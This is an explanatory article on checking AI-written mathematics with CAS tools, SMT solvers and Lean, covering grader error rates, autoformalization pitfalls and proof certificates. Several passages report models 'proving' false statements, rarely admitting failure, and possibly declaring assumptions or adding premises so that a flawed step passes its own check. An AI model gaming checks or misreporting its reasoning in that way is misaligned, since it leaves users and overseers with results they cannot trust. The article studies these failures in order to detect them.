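# Checking AI-written mathematics with proof assistants, computer algebra systems and SMT solvers

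## What does it mean to check a model's mathematics with a formal tool?

Large language models write mathematical solutions in prose and formulas that tend to read well even when they are wrong. Formal checking gives some part of a solution to a second program that works by exact rules, so how well the solution reads doesn't affect the result. Most formal checking uses three kinds of program: computer algebra systems, SMT solvers and proof assistants. Mathematicians and engineers used all three for years before language models could do substantial mathematics. What a passed check establishes depends on the tool and on which part of the solution it checked.

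### Why an answer key is not enough

The easiest way to grade a model is to compare its final answer with a key. This works for school contests with numerical answers, but models now score so high on them that there is little room to measure further improvement. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena evaluation platform, put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 97% on two such contests in May 2026. A key also can't show whether the reasoning is correct. For example, a model asked whether the sum of two odd numbers is even or odd might reply, "An odd number has the form 2k + 1, so the sum is (2k + 1) + (2k + 1) = 4k + 2 = 2(2k + 1), which is even." The answer matches the key, but the argument is wrong because it uses the same k for both numbers, so it covers 3 + 3 but not 3 + 5.

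In 2025, models often reached right answers through unsound reasoning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, tested models on 146 olympiad problems with a definite answer. The models got 80.1% of the answers right, but human readers found sound reasoning behind only 49.6% of those right answers. In one of the three groups of problems, none of the 13 right answers rested on sound reasoning. The gap varies a good deal between models. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, had 13 judges with olympiad backgrounds grade more than 5,000 proofs. Requiring a valid proof as well as a right answer lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8% and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%, although the two had scored about the same on answers alone. The gap has probably shrunk on contest problems, because newer models reason better. GPT-5.5, for example,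 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad, where graders mark whole proofs.

It is unclear whether giving the model its own tools helps overall. *From Proof to Program* (2025) compared seven models with and without tools and found that they gave more correct final answers with tools, but their reasoning was somewhat weaker on average.

Research problems often have no answer key, and the result people want is a proof. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) point out in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* that mathematicians reject a result based on faulty reasoning even when the number is correct. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, the best model in the second round of First Proof, a set of ten research-level questions, got six or seven "basically right". Someone asking a new question cannot tell from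 the prose whether the proof is right, and wrong answers seldom come with a warning. Of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions that Dekoninck and colleagues analysed, only 114 contained an admission of failure. MathArena also tests models by altering statements from recent papers to make them false and then asking for proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 declined to "prove" them 72% of the time. The next-best model declined 38% of the time, and many declined less than 20% of the time.

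A second model can help grade a proof, but someone else must still decide whether to believe its verdict. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 888 machine-written, university-level proofs that experts had already judged. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5, the best at catching invalid proofs, rejected about 74% of them. The team had deliberately kept proofs on which an automatic grader wavered, so everyday proofs are probably easier to judge. Model graders did much better on the 2026 olympiad, where human review barely changed the marks of a three-model jury. However, one of those models individually scored Claude Opus 4.6's work at 66%, while the reviewers scored it at 47%.

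### What goes in and what comes out

A **computer algebra system** (CAS), such as SymPy, Mathematica or Sage, takes a formula and a command and returns another formula. For example, it can factor (2j + 1) + (2k + 1), where each odd number has its own letter, into 2(j + k + 1). This establishes an identity, meaning that the two expressions are equal for all values of j and k. To conclude that the sum of two odd numbers is even, a person or the model still has to supply the facts that every odd number has the form 2j + 1, that j + k + 1 is a whole number, and that twice a whole number is even. The flawed solution above also passes this check, because (2k + 1) + (2k + 1) = 2(2k + 1) is a true identity.

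An **SMT solver** (the letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories"; Z3 and cvc5 are common choices) takes a list of constraints and returns one of three verdicts. "Satisfiable" means that some choice of values meets all the constraints at once, and the solver can usually print such a choice. "Unsatisfiable" means that no choice does. "Unknown" means that the solver stopped without deciding. To establish a general claim, the user asks for a counterexample and hopes that none exists:

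```
(declare-const x Int)
(declare-const y Int)
(assert (= (mod x 2) 1))
(assert (= (mod y 2) 1))
(assert (not (= (mod (+ x y) 2) 0)))
(check-sat)
```

The first two assertions make x and y odd, and the third makes their sum not even. The solver returns `unsat`. Since x and y range over all the integers, this settles the claim for every pair. If the third assertion is changed to require a sum not divisible by 4, the solver returns `sat`, and x = 1, y = 1 is a counterexample to the claim that 4 always divides the sum. The solver checks the claim itself, whereas the CAS checked only the algebra inside it. By default, though, the solver gives no reasons for its answer, and it can easily return `unknown` when constraints multiply variables together or contain "for every".

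A **proof assistant** (Lean, Isabelle, Rocq) takes a statement and a proof, both written in a formal language, and accepts or rejects the proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one with every step checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Proof assistants are not restricted to algebra or arithmetic constraints, but somebody has to find the proof and write it out.

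### One theorem in Lean, line by line

Lean's main shared library, Mathlib, already contains the theorem about odd numbers. LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Algebra.Ring.Parity* lists it under the name `Odd.add_odd`, with a compact proof of four lines. The version below proves the same fact for the integers in plainer steps:

```lean
theorem sum_of_odds (x y : ℤ) (hx : Odd x) (hy : Odd y) :
    Even (x + y) := by
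  obtain ⟨j, hj⟩ := hx
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := hy
  refine ⟨j + k + 1, ?_⟩
  rw [hj, hk]
  ring
```

`Odd` comes from Mathlib, where a number x is odd if some k satisfies x = 2k + 1. The definition applies to various number systems, and ℤ specifies the integers here. Everything from `theorem` to `:=` is the formal statement: if x and y are odd integers, then x + y is even. The labels `hx` and `hy` name the two assumptions. Everything after `by` is the proof, and each line is a tactic, a command that tells Lean how to make progress on what remains to be proved.

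- The two `obtain` lines unpack the assumptions. Each odd number comes with its own witness, j for x and k for y, and `hj` and `hk` record that x = 2j + 1 and y = 2k + 1.
- `refine` deals with the word "even". In Mathlib a number is even if it equals r + r for some r. The proof offers r = j + k + 1 and leaves the equation x + y = (j + k + 1) + (j + k + 1) still to show.
- `rw` replaces x by 2j + 1 and y by 2k + 1.
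- `ring` closes the proof, since both sides now agree by the ordinary rules of algebra.

If the proof had used r = j + k, the two sides would have differed by 2, `ring` could not have proved them equal, and Lean would have rejected the proof.

Tactics can be far more powerful than these. Lean's home page shows one, `grind`, that proves without further help that no integers x and y satisfy both 27 ≤ 11x + 13y ≤ 45 and −10 ≤ 7x − 9y ≤ 4, a problem one might otherwise give to an SMT solver. Powerful programs have bugs, so Lean does not accept a tactic's success as proof. According to Lean's reference manual, each tactic produces a proof term, which is a complete proof in Lean's small core language. A separate program, the kernel, then checks that term, and it "does nothing other than check proof terms". *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as the minimum machinery needed to build and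 check expressions in Lean's logic. A buggy tactic can therefore fail or waste time, but it cannot by itself get a false theorem accepted, although a bug in the kernel could.

People writing proofs with Mathlib don't have to start from the axioms. The library supplies the definitions of `Odd` and `Even` and the tactic `ring`, and anyone writing a later proof can cite `Odd.add_odd` by name instead of proving it again. According to Hales, the library has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, from more than 700 contributors.

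An author who cannot yet prove a step in Lean may write `sorry` in its place, and Lean will issue a warning and continue. `sorry` uses an axiom, `sorryAx`, which the Lean manual notes "can be used to prove anything". The `sorry` may also be in an earlier lemma that the theorem depends on, in which case the editor still shows its marks of success, according to *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference. The command `#print axioms` exposes the gap by listing every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. A finished proof should depend on at most the three standard axioms.

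### From the model's prose to a verdict

The procedure has the same four steps with any tool, and each step can introduce its own errors. A model generates a solution, something translates all or part of it into the tool's language, the tool checks the translation, and the result goes back to a user or to the model for another attempt.

| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | The model writes a solution in prose | The answer is wrong, or a bad step leads to a right answer |
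| Translate | Prose becomes a formula, a list of constraints or a Lean file | The formal version means something else, or repairs a wrong step |
| Check | The tool returns its verdict | The tool runs out of time, nobody finds a proof of a true statement, or (rarely) the checker has a bug |
| Return | A person or program acts on the verdict | The reader takes the verdict to cover more than the tool checked |

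Translating mathematics into a formal language used to be the laborious step. Hales estimated that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years. Models now do much of this work. *Autoformalization in the Era of Large Language Models* (Weng, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines autoformalization as transforming informal mathematical propositions into verifiable formal ones; others, including Hales, also use the word for translating whole proofs. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an autoformalized proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines of Lean that took 11 days to generate.

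Weng and colleagues also caution in their survey that a translation may compile and still be incorrect. For example, suppose the translator declares x and y to be rational numbers instead of integers. The definition of `Odd` then requires only some rational k with x = 2k + 1. Since k = (x − 1)/2 always works, every rational number is odd, including 1/3. Lean correctly accepts the theorem, but the theorem is no longer about odd integers. A false certificate is an accepted proof of a claim other than the one at issue, or an accepted proof attached to a wrong answer.

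Failed checks need to be interpreted as carefully as successful ones. In 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote valid prose proofs for almost 83% of a sample of problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate contest, while the best formal prover they considered solved under 19% of the benchmark the sample came from. Most formal failures at that time evidently occurred because the prover did not find a formal proof, so they were not evidence against the mathematics. Systems have improved a great deal since then, but a rejected proof still shows only that this proof does not work, and the statement may still be true.

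### Answer, statement and argument

A check of the flawed solution about odd numbers could target three things. The first is its **answer**, "even". An answer key can confirm that, and for a numerical problem a CAS can often recompute the answer independently. The second is the **statement** that the sum of any two odd integers is even. The SMT solver confirmed it with `unsat`, and Lean confirms it by accepting `Odd.add_odd` for the integers. Neither result depends on anything the model wrote after stating its conclusion.

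The **argument** is the chain of steps the model offered, and this is where the solution fails. Its hidden step is that for any two odd numbers x and y there is a single k with x = 2k + 1 and y = 2k + 1. This is false for x = 1 and y = 3, and an SMT solver would find a counterexample immediately if given the step as a separate claim. But the solver can catch the error only if the translation preserves it. A translator who knows the standard proof will probably write two letters where the model wrote one, and Lean will accept the result. This silent correction removes the error before the check begins.

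A formal proof can differ from the argument the model wrote, because many different proofs can establish the same statement and the kernel accepts any valid one. In the Zulip Chat Archive, where Lean users trade advice, someone trying to reproduce what a student would write on paper objects that Mathlib's proof of `Odd.add_odd` is not explicit enough, and gives a longer proof of a similar fact with every step spelled out. The kernel accepts either style. Any valid proof is enough for a mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem holds, but a teacher grading the solution, or a developer who wants to train a model to reason soundly, needs the model's argument checked as written, including its mistakes.

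## What can a computer algebra system check, and where does it go wrong?

A computer algebra system (CAS) can redo a model's calculation, check a single algebraic step, or decide whether the model's answer equals the one in an answer key. It is fast and usually right, but it gives no proof of its results, and they can depend on unstated assumptions, such as that a variable is positive.

### Running the calculation as code

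Early language models often made arithmetic slips even when they had broken a problem into the right steps. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) had the model write a short Python program, and the interpreter then computed the answer. With this method, OpenAI's Codex beat Google's PaLM-540B, which reasoned in prose, by 15 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Program of Thoughts, also from 2022, worked in much the same way. ToRA (2023) alternated prose with code and returned each result to the model before the next step.

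Running code removes arithmetic errors but not errors in setting up the problem. Suppose three pens cost £2 and the question asks for the price of twelve. The right program is `12 / 3 * 2`, which gives 8. If the model writes `12 * 3 / 2`, Python returns 18 and reports no error, because the arithmetic is correct even though the formula is wrong.

A program can also test a general claim one case at a time. This can refute the claim, but can't prove it when there are infinitely many cases. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, so the claim that it is always prime would pass the first 40 tests. The claim fails at n = 40, where the value is 1681, or 41².

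### Checking one step

It is often easier to check a result than to find it. Finding an antiderivative can take ingenuity, while differentiation is mechanical. If a model states that x sin x + cos x is an antiderivative of x cos x, this short Python program checks the step with SymPy:

```python
from sympy import *
x = symbols('x')
simplify(diff(x*sin(x) + cos(x), x) - x*cos(x))
```

The derivative is sin x + x cos x − sin x, which equals x cos x, so the program returns 0 and the step is right. If the model had made a sign error and written x sin x − cos x, the program would have returned 2 sin x.

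The solution can still misuse a correct antiderivative. For example, −1/x is an antiderivative of 1/x², and substituting the endpoints gives −2 for the integral of 1/x² from −1 to 1. That can't be right, since 1/x² is never negative. The integral is infinite, and the substitution is invalid because the interval contains 0, where neither function is defined.

For an identity between two polynomials, a CAS can expand both sides and compare them term by term. With many variables the expansion can become enormous, and it is much cheaper to substitute random numbers. Let P be the difference between the two sides. If the identity is true, P is zero everywhere. If it is false, P could still happen to be zero at the chosen point, and the Schwartz–Zippel lemma limits the chance of that. For a nonzero polynomial P of total degree d, with a value for each variable drawn independently and uniformly from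 a finite set S of numbers,

Pr[P = 0 at the chosen point] ≤ d / |S|.

With degree 10 and a million possible values, a false identity passes one trial with probability at most 10/1,000,000 = 10⁻⁵, and three independent trials with probability at most (10⁻⁵)³ = 10⁻¹⁵. A single nonzero result disproves the identity.

The bound requires random values. The polynomial x(x − 1)(x − 2)···(x − 9) has degree 10 and is zero at every integer from 0 to 9, so someone who tried only those ten values would conclude that it is always zero. The bound also requires exact arithmetic, because rounding can make a small nonzero value look like zero. The lemma covers only polynomials, so it gives no guarantee for expressions with square roots or sines.

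Student and model solutions often replace √(x²) with x. This is wrong at x = −1, where √(x²) = 1. For real x, the correct simplification is |x|. SymPy's result depends on what the user has declared about x. With no declaration, x might be complex, so SymPy leaves √(x²) unchanged. It returns |x| if the user declares x real, and x if the user declares it positive. A model that writes its own check can therefore declare x positive, perhaps only to make the expression simplify, and the wrong step will pass.

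### Unstated conditions, undecidable questions and bugs

The designers of a CAS have to decide how to treat special cases when the user declares no assumptions about the variables. Harrison (1994), in *Theorem Provers and Computer Algebra Systems*, pointed out that the user is supposed to believe that the expression a CAS returns equals the original. Cancelling (x² − 1)/(x − 1) to x + 1, for example, ignores the point x = 1, where the first expression has no value. Harrison also found that Maple gave 0 for the integral of √(x²) from −1 to 1. The correct value is 1; replacing √(x²) with x gives 0. Mathematica gave 0 for the integral of 1/√(x²) over the same interval, but that integral is infinite.

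Complex numbers cause similar trouble, because a nonzero number has two square roots and infinitely many logarithms, so the software has to choose one branch of each function. The rule √a · √b = √(ab) holds for positive numbers but fails for a = b = −1, where the left side is i · i = −1 and the right side is √1 = 1.

Those Maple and Mathematica versions are more than 30 years old, and their particular errors may be long gone, but a later version of Maple made the same kind of error. In 2007, Kaliszyk and Wiedijk showed Maple giving two values for the integral of e^(−(x−1)²)/√x from 0 to infinity. Its symbolic formula came to about 0.412, while its numerical integration gave about 1.974. The symbolic answer is wrong, because the integrand is positive and is at least e⁻¹/√x between 0 and 1, so that interval alone contributes at least 2/e, or about 0.74. Comparing a symbolic result with a numerical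 one is an easy way to catch such errors, though it can't prove that the symbolic result is right.

Better engineering can fix bugs, but no program can decide every question of equality. Richardson's theorem (1968) states that no algorithm can always decide whether an expression in x is zero for every x. The theorem applies to expressions built from x, the rational numbers, π and log 2, using addition, subtraction, multiplication, composition, and the sine, exponential and absolute value functions. Algorithms do exist for narrower classes, including polynomials. Outside those classes, if a CAS fails to simplify the difference between two sides to 0, the sides may still be equal. A numerical value of the difference clearly away from 0 would show that they aren't.

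Even when a CAS is right, it normally returns only the answer. The user can't inspect the steps behind it and has to trust a large body of code, with no kernel to check the results.

### How often do graders reject correct answers?

The most common use of symbolic checking is probably grading. A typical grader extracts the final answer from the model's text, standardizes the notation and compares it with the key. Comparing text alone would reject √2/2 when the key has 1/√2. A CAS can subtract one from the other and simplify the difference to 0, so the grader can accept the answer. Most errors come from misreading the answer, and graders reject correct answers much more often than they accept wrong ones.

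In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 8,000 model answers to problems from four training datasets. GPT-4o labelled each answer right or wrong, and its labels agreed closely with human judgments on a sample of 1,000. The team ran three popular rule-based graders on the answers from one strong model. More than 99% of the answers the graders accepted were right, but the graders accepted only 86% of the right answers on average, and 78% on the hardest dataset, Skywork-OR1. They rejected a larger share of right answers from stronger models, apparently because those models solve harder problems, whose answers are more complicated to write down. The models tested are now old, so the figures for current models could well be different.

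The rejected answers can look almost identical to the answer key. *TinyV* (2025) describes a grader that rejected (−∞, −3) ∪ (3, ∞) because the key had +∞ instead of ∞. In an example from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), the key listed the integers from −2 to 2 and from 10 to 14, and a model gave the same ten numbers in two boxes instead of one. One rule-based grader accepted this answer and two rejected it.

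Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured these failures without needing anyone to judge the answers. Xin took 2,990 answers from existing datasets, added 2,000 synthetic ones in standard forms, and rewrote them in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a space or leaving a fraction unreduced. Any rejection of such a rewrite is therefore the grader's error. The audit covered 307,420 verdicts from four graders, two of which were the same library, Math-Verify, with different settings. The SymPy grader compares the text first, then the numerical values, and finally the symbolic expressions. The table counts only the kinds of rewrite that each grader is supposed to handle.

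| Grader | Equivalent answers accepted | Inputs with any verdict | Largest cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text clean-up from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 100% | Spaces and punctuation (50.3% of failures) |
| Three-stage grader with SymPy | 87.3% | 87.3% | Crashes on unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% | Spaces and punctuation (93.0%) |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | Spaces and punctuation (74.1%) |

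Of the four graders, the one that only cleans up text did best. The SymPy grader never marked an equivalent answer wrong, but it returned no verdict on about one input in eight. It was also the only one to accept answers that were off by one. It treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000, so it accepted 10,001 when the key had 10,000. It accepted every off-by-one answer it graded when the key was 10,000 or more, and none when the key was smaller. That tolerance is reasonable for rounded decimals but not for questions about whole numbers.

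Xin's percentages show how much the choice of grader can matter. The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent pairs, and people who publish benchmark scores seldom say which setting they used. The percentages don't estimate how many marks a real model loses, because models don't produce these rewrites equally often.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of grading errors and found the same general pattern. They cite an audit of about 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% of which were correct. That figure is a share of rejected answers, while the 14% that Huang and colleagues' graders missed is a share of correct answers, so the two aren't directly comparable. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 answers right, and the grader rejects all 30 wrong answers and 10 of the right ones. The grader has missed 14% of the right answers, but 25% of the answers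 it rejected were right.

When a rule-based grader accepts an answer, that is therefore good evidence that the answer matches the key, but a rejection is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. Huang and colleagues gave the rejected answers to a language model for a second opinion. The combined grader accepted about 3 percentage points more of the right answers, and over 98% of the answers it accepted were still right. Using a language model for all the grading is riskier. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of the right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model grader rejected 16.2% of the right answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. Such errors matter more when the verdicts are used as rewards in training.

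### Using a CAS to find a proof that a proof assistant can check

Researchers were linking computer algebra systems to proof assistants long before language models could write proofs. In some of these links, the proof assistant accepted the algebra system's results without checking them. *A bi-directional extensible interface between Lean and Mathematica* (2021) describes one between Isabelle and Maple that let users import Maple's equations as rules for rewriting expressions. If Maple returned a false equation, it would go straight into the proof.

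Harrison and Théry (1998), in *A Sceptic's Approach to Combining HOL and Maple*, separated the search for a solution from the check. Maple does the searching, and the proof assistant HOL accepts nothing from Maple until it has proved it. Harrison's earlier talk works through the integral of sin³u from 0 to t. Maple's answer is

−(1/3) sin²t cos t − (2/3) cos t + 2/3.

HOL can differentiate this, which gives −(1/3)(2 sin t cos²t − sin³t) + (2/3) sin t. The result should equal sin³t, but neither HOL nor Maple could simplify it to that. So Harrison wrote x for sin t and y for cos t, subtracted x³, and asked Maple to factorise what was left:

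−(1/3)(2xy² − x³) + (2/3)x − x³ = −(2/3) x (y² + x² − 1).

HOL can confirm the factorisation by multiplying out. The last factor, sin²t + cos²t − 1, is 0, so Maple's antiderivative has the correct derivative, and the fundamental theorem of calculus then gives the integral. If Maple had returned a wrong antiderivative or factorisation, HOL could not have completed the proof.

The factorisation in this example is a certificate, which is extra information that makes a result easy to check. *Combination and certification of proof tools* (Harrison, 2013) gives a simpler example, the claim that 2³² + 1 is not prime. The certificate is 2³² + 1 = 641 × 6,700,417. Factoring large numbers takes sophisticated programs, but checking this factorisation takes one multiplication.

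Lean's library has a tactic, `linear_combination`, that checks certificates for equations. The tutorial *Basics of polyrith* includes this problem, though with other letters: given complex numbers with ac = b² and bd = c², show that c(ad − bc) = 0. The certificate consists of two multipliers, d for the first equation and b for the second:

```lean
example {a b c d : ℂ} (h₁ : a * c = b ^ 2) (h₂ : b * d = c ^ 2) :
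    c * (a * d - b * c) = 0 := by
  linear_combination d * h₁ + b * h₂
```

To check it by hand, move everything in each equation to the left. The assumptions become ac − b² = 0 and bd − c² = 0. Multiply them by d and b and add:

d(ac − b²) + b(bd − c²) = dac − db² + b²d − bc² = dac − bc² = c(ad − bc).

The two middle terms cancel, which leaves exactly the expression in the goal. Both brackets on the left are 0 by assumption, so that expression is 0 as well. Lean's `linear_combination` tactic makes the same check. According to Mathlib's *linear_combination Tactic* documentation, it subtracts the weighted sum from the goal and calls `ring1`, which must prove that the result is 0. If the second multiplier were −b, the remainder would be 2b(bd − c²), which is not the zero polynomial, so `ring1` would fail and Lean would reject the proof.

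Lean checks the multipliers the same way whether they come from a person, a language model or a CAS. A companion tactic, `polyrith`, used to get them automatically from a public server running Sage. Mathlib's *polyrith Tactic* page now lists the tactic as unsupported because the server has shut down. In a reply to Irving (2025), *Is there a substitute for polyrith yet?*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote that too much traffic, possibly from AI models, had overwhelmed the server. Certificates that `polyrith` already found still work because checking them doesn't involve Sage. Shen, Guo and colleagues have since built tactics that can call SageMath or SymPy on the user's own computer and verify the results (*Automated Tactics for Polynomial Reasoning in Lean 4*).

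A certificate also prevents unstated assumptions, at least in the step as written in Lean. The example above declares its variables to be complex numbers and lists both equations it relies on. Similarly, nobody can prove √(x²) = x for real x in Lean without assuming that x is at least 0.

Failing to find a certificate doesn't show that a claim is false. For example, if x² = 0 then x = 0, but no polynomial multiple of x² equals x, so the simplest kind of certificate doesn't exist. `linear_combination` has an option for this case that proves x² = 0 and deduces x = 0 from it. Harrison considers factorisations and indefinite integrals easy to certify and definite integrals hard.

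Certificates can also be too big to check. Ballard, Leykin and colleagues connected Lean to Macaulay2, a CAS for algebraic geometry, in *A Macaulay2-Lean interface for proofs in Lean*. On one problem with four assumptions, Macaulay2 found the multipliers in a few seconds on a desktop computer, but the largest had 16,024 terms. Lean could not prove the final equation, and the expression's size caused difficulties even when the team replaced that proof with `sorry`.

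## What can an SMT solver check, and what does its verdict prove?

An SMT solver can check whether a conclusion follows from a list of premises by searching for a case in which every premise is true and the conclusion is false. The verdict applies only to the formulas the solver received, so if a language model has mistranslated the problem, the verdict can be correct for those formulas even though the answer to the original problem is wrong.

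### Looking for a counterexample

Suppose two numbers add up to 10, the first is 4 more than the second, and a model claims that the first is 6. The premises are x + y = 10 and x − y = 4. To test the claim, add its negation, x ≠ 6, and ask whether all three can hold at once. This script does so for x = 6 and then for x = 7:

```
(declare-const x Int)
(declare-const y Int)
(assert (= (+ x y) 10))
(assert (= (- x y) 4))
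(check-sat)               ; premises alone: sat
(push 1)
(assert (not (= x 6)))
(check-sat)               ; sat, with x = 7 and y = 3
(pop 1)                   ; drop the assumption about 6
(assert (not (= x 7)))
(check-sat)               ; unsat
```

The second check returns `sat`, and the solver can print x = 7, y = 3. These values, called a countermodel, satisfy both premises, so x doesn't have to be 6. The last check returns `unsat`, so the premises have no solution with x ≠ 7, and x = 7 follows. Adding the two premises by hand gives 2x = 14, which also gives x = 7.

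A countermodel shows that the premises don't force the claim, but the claim may still be possible. If the only premise were x + y = 10, the claim x = 7 would fail the check because of x = 6, y = 4, although x = 7, y = 3 is also a solution. A second query, with the claim itself in place of its negation, separates the two situations:

| Premises + negated claim | Premises + claim | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
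| `unsat` | `sat` | The claim follows |
| `sat` | `unsat` | The premises rule the claim out |
| `sat` | `sat` | The premises leave the claim open |
| `unsat` | `unsat` | The premises contradict each other |

The first `check-sat` in the script catches the case in the last row. Suppose the translator had written x + y = 4 for the second premise. Since x + y cannot equal both 10 and 4, no values would satisfy the premises, so no answer could have a counterexample. The solver would return `unsat` for the negation of x = 6, of x = 7 and of x = 1,000,000, and a program that read only that verdict would accept all three answers.

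Testing the premises first catches this mistake but not every mistake. If the translator had written x − y = 2, the premises would be consistent, and the solver would confirm the wrong answer, x = 6.

### Which questions can a solver settle?

The solver uses separate programs for logic and arithmetic. *Navigating the Universe of Z3 Theory Solvers*, by Bjørner and Nachmanson, describes how Z3 builds its theory solvers, including one for arithmetic, around a SAT solver, which deals only with true and false. In the example, the condition x ≠ 7 amounts to "x < 7 or x > 7". The SAT solver picks, say, x < 7, and the arithmetic solver tests it against the premises. The premises give 2x = 14, so x < 7 is impossible, and the SAT solver records the conflict and tries x > 7. That also conflicts with the premises, so no options remain and the solver returns `unsat`.

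The kind of arithmetic determines whether this process always finishes. A theory is decidable if some algorithm answers every question in it correctly in finite time. **Linear arithmetic**, in which formulas may multiply a variable by a constant but not by another variable, is decidable for both integers and real numbers. The earlier check on odd numbers used linear arithmetic, because it only took remainders on division by 2.

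**Polynomial arithmetic over the real numbers** is decidable as well. Logicians call it the theory of real closed fields, and Alfred Tarski found the first algorithm for deciding it. A solver can therefore prove that x² + y² ≥ 2xy for all real x and y by showing that no real values satisfy x² + y² < 2xy. But the general algorithms can be extremely slow, and a problem with many variables may take too long to solve in practice.

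**Polynomial arithmetic over the integers** is undecidable. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has an integer solution. Solvers can still settle many individual cases, but not all of them. For example, x³ + y³ + z³ = 42 has an integer solution, but the one mathematicians found in 2019 uses 17-digit numbers, and a general-purpose solver would almost certainly stop without finding it.

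SMT solvers also have trouble with induction. For example, to help prove that 1 + 2 + ··· + n = n(n + 1)/2 for every positive whole number n, a solver can check the case n = 1 and the step from k to k + 1, which requires showing that k(k + 1)/2 + (k + 1) always equals (k + 1)(k + 2)/2. But the rule that these two facts prove the claim for every n normally has to come from outside the solver. If the user instead defines the sum step by step and asks for a counterexample, the solver may rule out n = 1, n = 2, n = 3 and so on without ever finishing. Some solvers, including cvc5, can attempt simple inductions, but proof assistants are much better suited to induction.

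An `unknown` verdict or a timeout is not evidence for or against the claim. Rewriting the question may help, since *Z3 Internals (Draft)* notes that some encodings of a formula are more likely to be solved than others. But even a change that doesn't affect the formula's meaning, such as renaming a variable, can turn a quick proof into a timeout. *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability* suggests that this instability often comes from fixable engineering problems rather than a theoretical limit.

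### From solving problems to checking steps

The first systems to combine language models with these solvers used the solver to find the answer, not to check an argument the model had written. In SatLM (2023), the model lists a problem's constraints and the solver works out what satisfies them. With PAL, the model has to write a program that computes x, such as `(10 + 4) / 2`, whereas with SatLM it only has to state the two equations. Logic-LM, also from 2023, sends the solver's error messages back to the model so that it can correct its translation of the problem.

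*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) checks the argument itself. A language model translates each step of a written solution into logic, and Z3 tests whether the earlier steps imply it, contradict it or do neither. If they do neither, the model proposes extra premises from the question, a source document or common sense, and Z3 tests the step again. If the step still doesn't follow, the system marks it "ungrounded".

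In the team's example, Charlie was born in 2005, and a step states that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. This doesn't follow from the birth year alone, so the model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. The team writes that a claim of "at most 15" would contradict that premise. But the premise sets only an upper limit, so Charlie could be ten, which satisfies both the premise and the claim. Z3 should therefore find the claim neither proved nor contradicted. A contradiction would need another premise, such as a lower limit on Charlie's age.

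Feng and colleagues tested solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet to logic puzzles, biomedical questions and tax-law questions. On the puzzles, from the ProofWriter dataset, 45.2% of solutions passed. Of those, 94.1% had the right final answer, compared with 75.8% of all solutions. On the biomedical questions, 25.3% passed, and 84.3% of those had the right answer, compared with 81.4% overall. About three quarters of the right biomedical answers failed the check, so failing was little evidence that an answer was wrong. These accuracy figures cover only final answers, so they don't show how often a solution that passed had sound reasoning.

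A pass means that the translated steps follow from the premises, including any that the model added. An added premise could make a bad argument pass. For example, the flawed proof about odd numbers used the same k for both numbers, and a model could "repair" the bad step by adding the premise x = y. Feng and colleagues use a second language model to look for unreasonable premises, so this part of the check has no formal guarantee.

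Mistranslation can also make a correct step look wrong or a wrong step look correct. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) describes a similar check for reasoning about computer programs, in which a model turns each step into an "if … then" formula. The model translated purely mathematical reasoning well but had trouble with some other structures and meanings.

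### When can a model's translation be trusted?

In *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared translating a problem for Z3 with letting the model answer in prose. They gave five models questions from four datasets and took five samples per question with each method. None of the datasets is mathematical in the usual sense, but comparing two of them shows how much the wording of a problem matters. ProofWriter states its facts and rules in simple, uniform sentences, while people wrote FOLIO's logic problems in more natural English.

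| Model | ProofWriter, prose | ProofWriter, Z3 | FOLIO, prose | FOLIO, Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 88.9% | 94.2% | 94.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.6% | 58.0% | 93.3% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49.0% | 66.6% | 90.1% | 56.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 40.6% | 75.4% | 90.2% | 73.2% |

The table omits the fifth model, DeepSeek-R1, because its ProofWriter run was incomplete. Z3 helped three of the four models in the table on ProofWriter and hurt all four on FOLIO. With Gemini 2.0 Flash's translations, Z3 accepted all 42 false FOLIO statements, though the same model had correctly labeled 37 of them false when it answered in prose. On StrategyQA, whose questions depend on general knowledge, o3-mini gained slightly from Z3 and the other four models lost between 8 and 23 percentage points.

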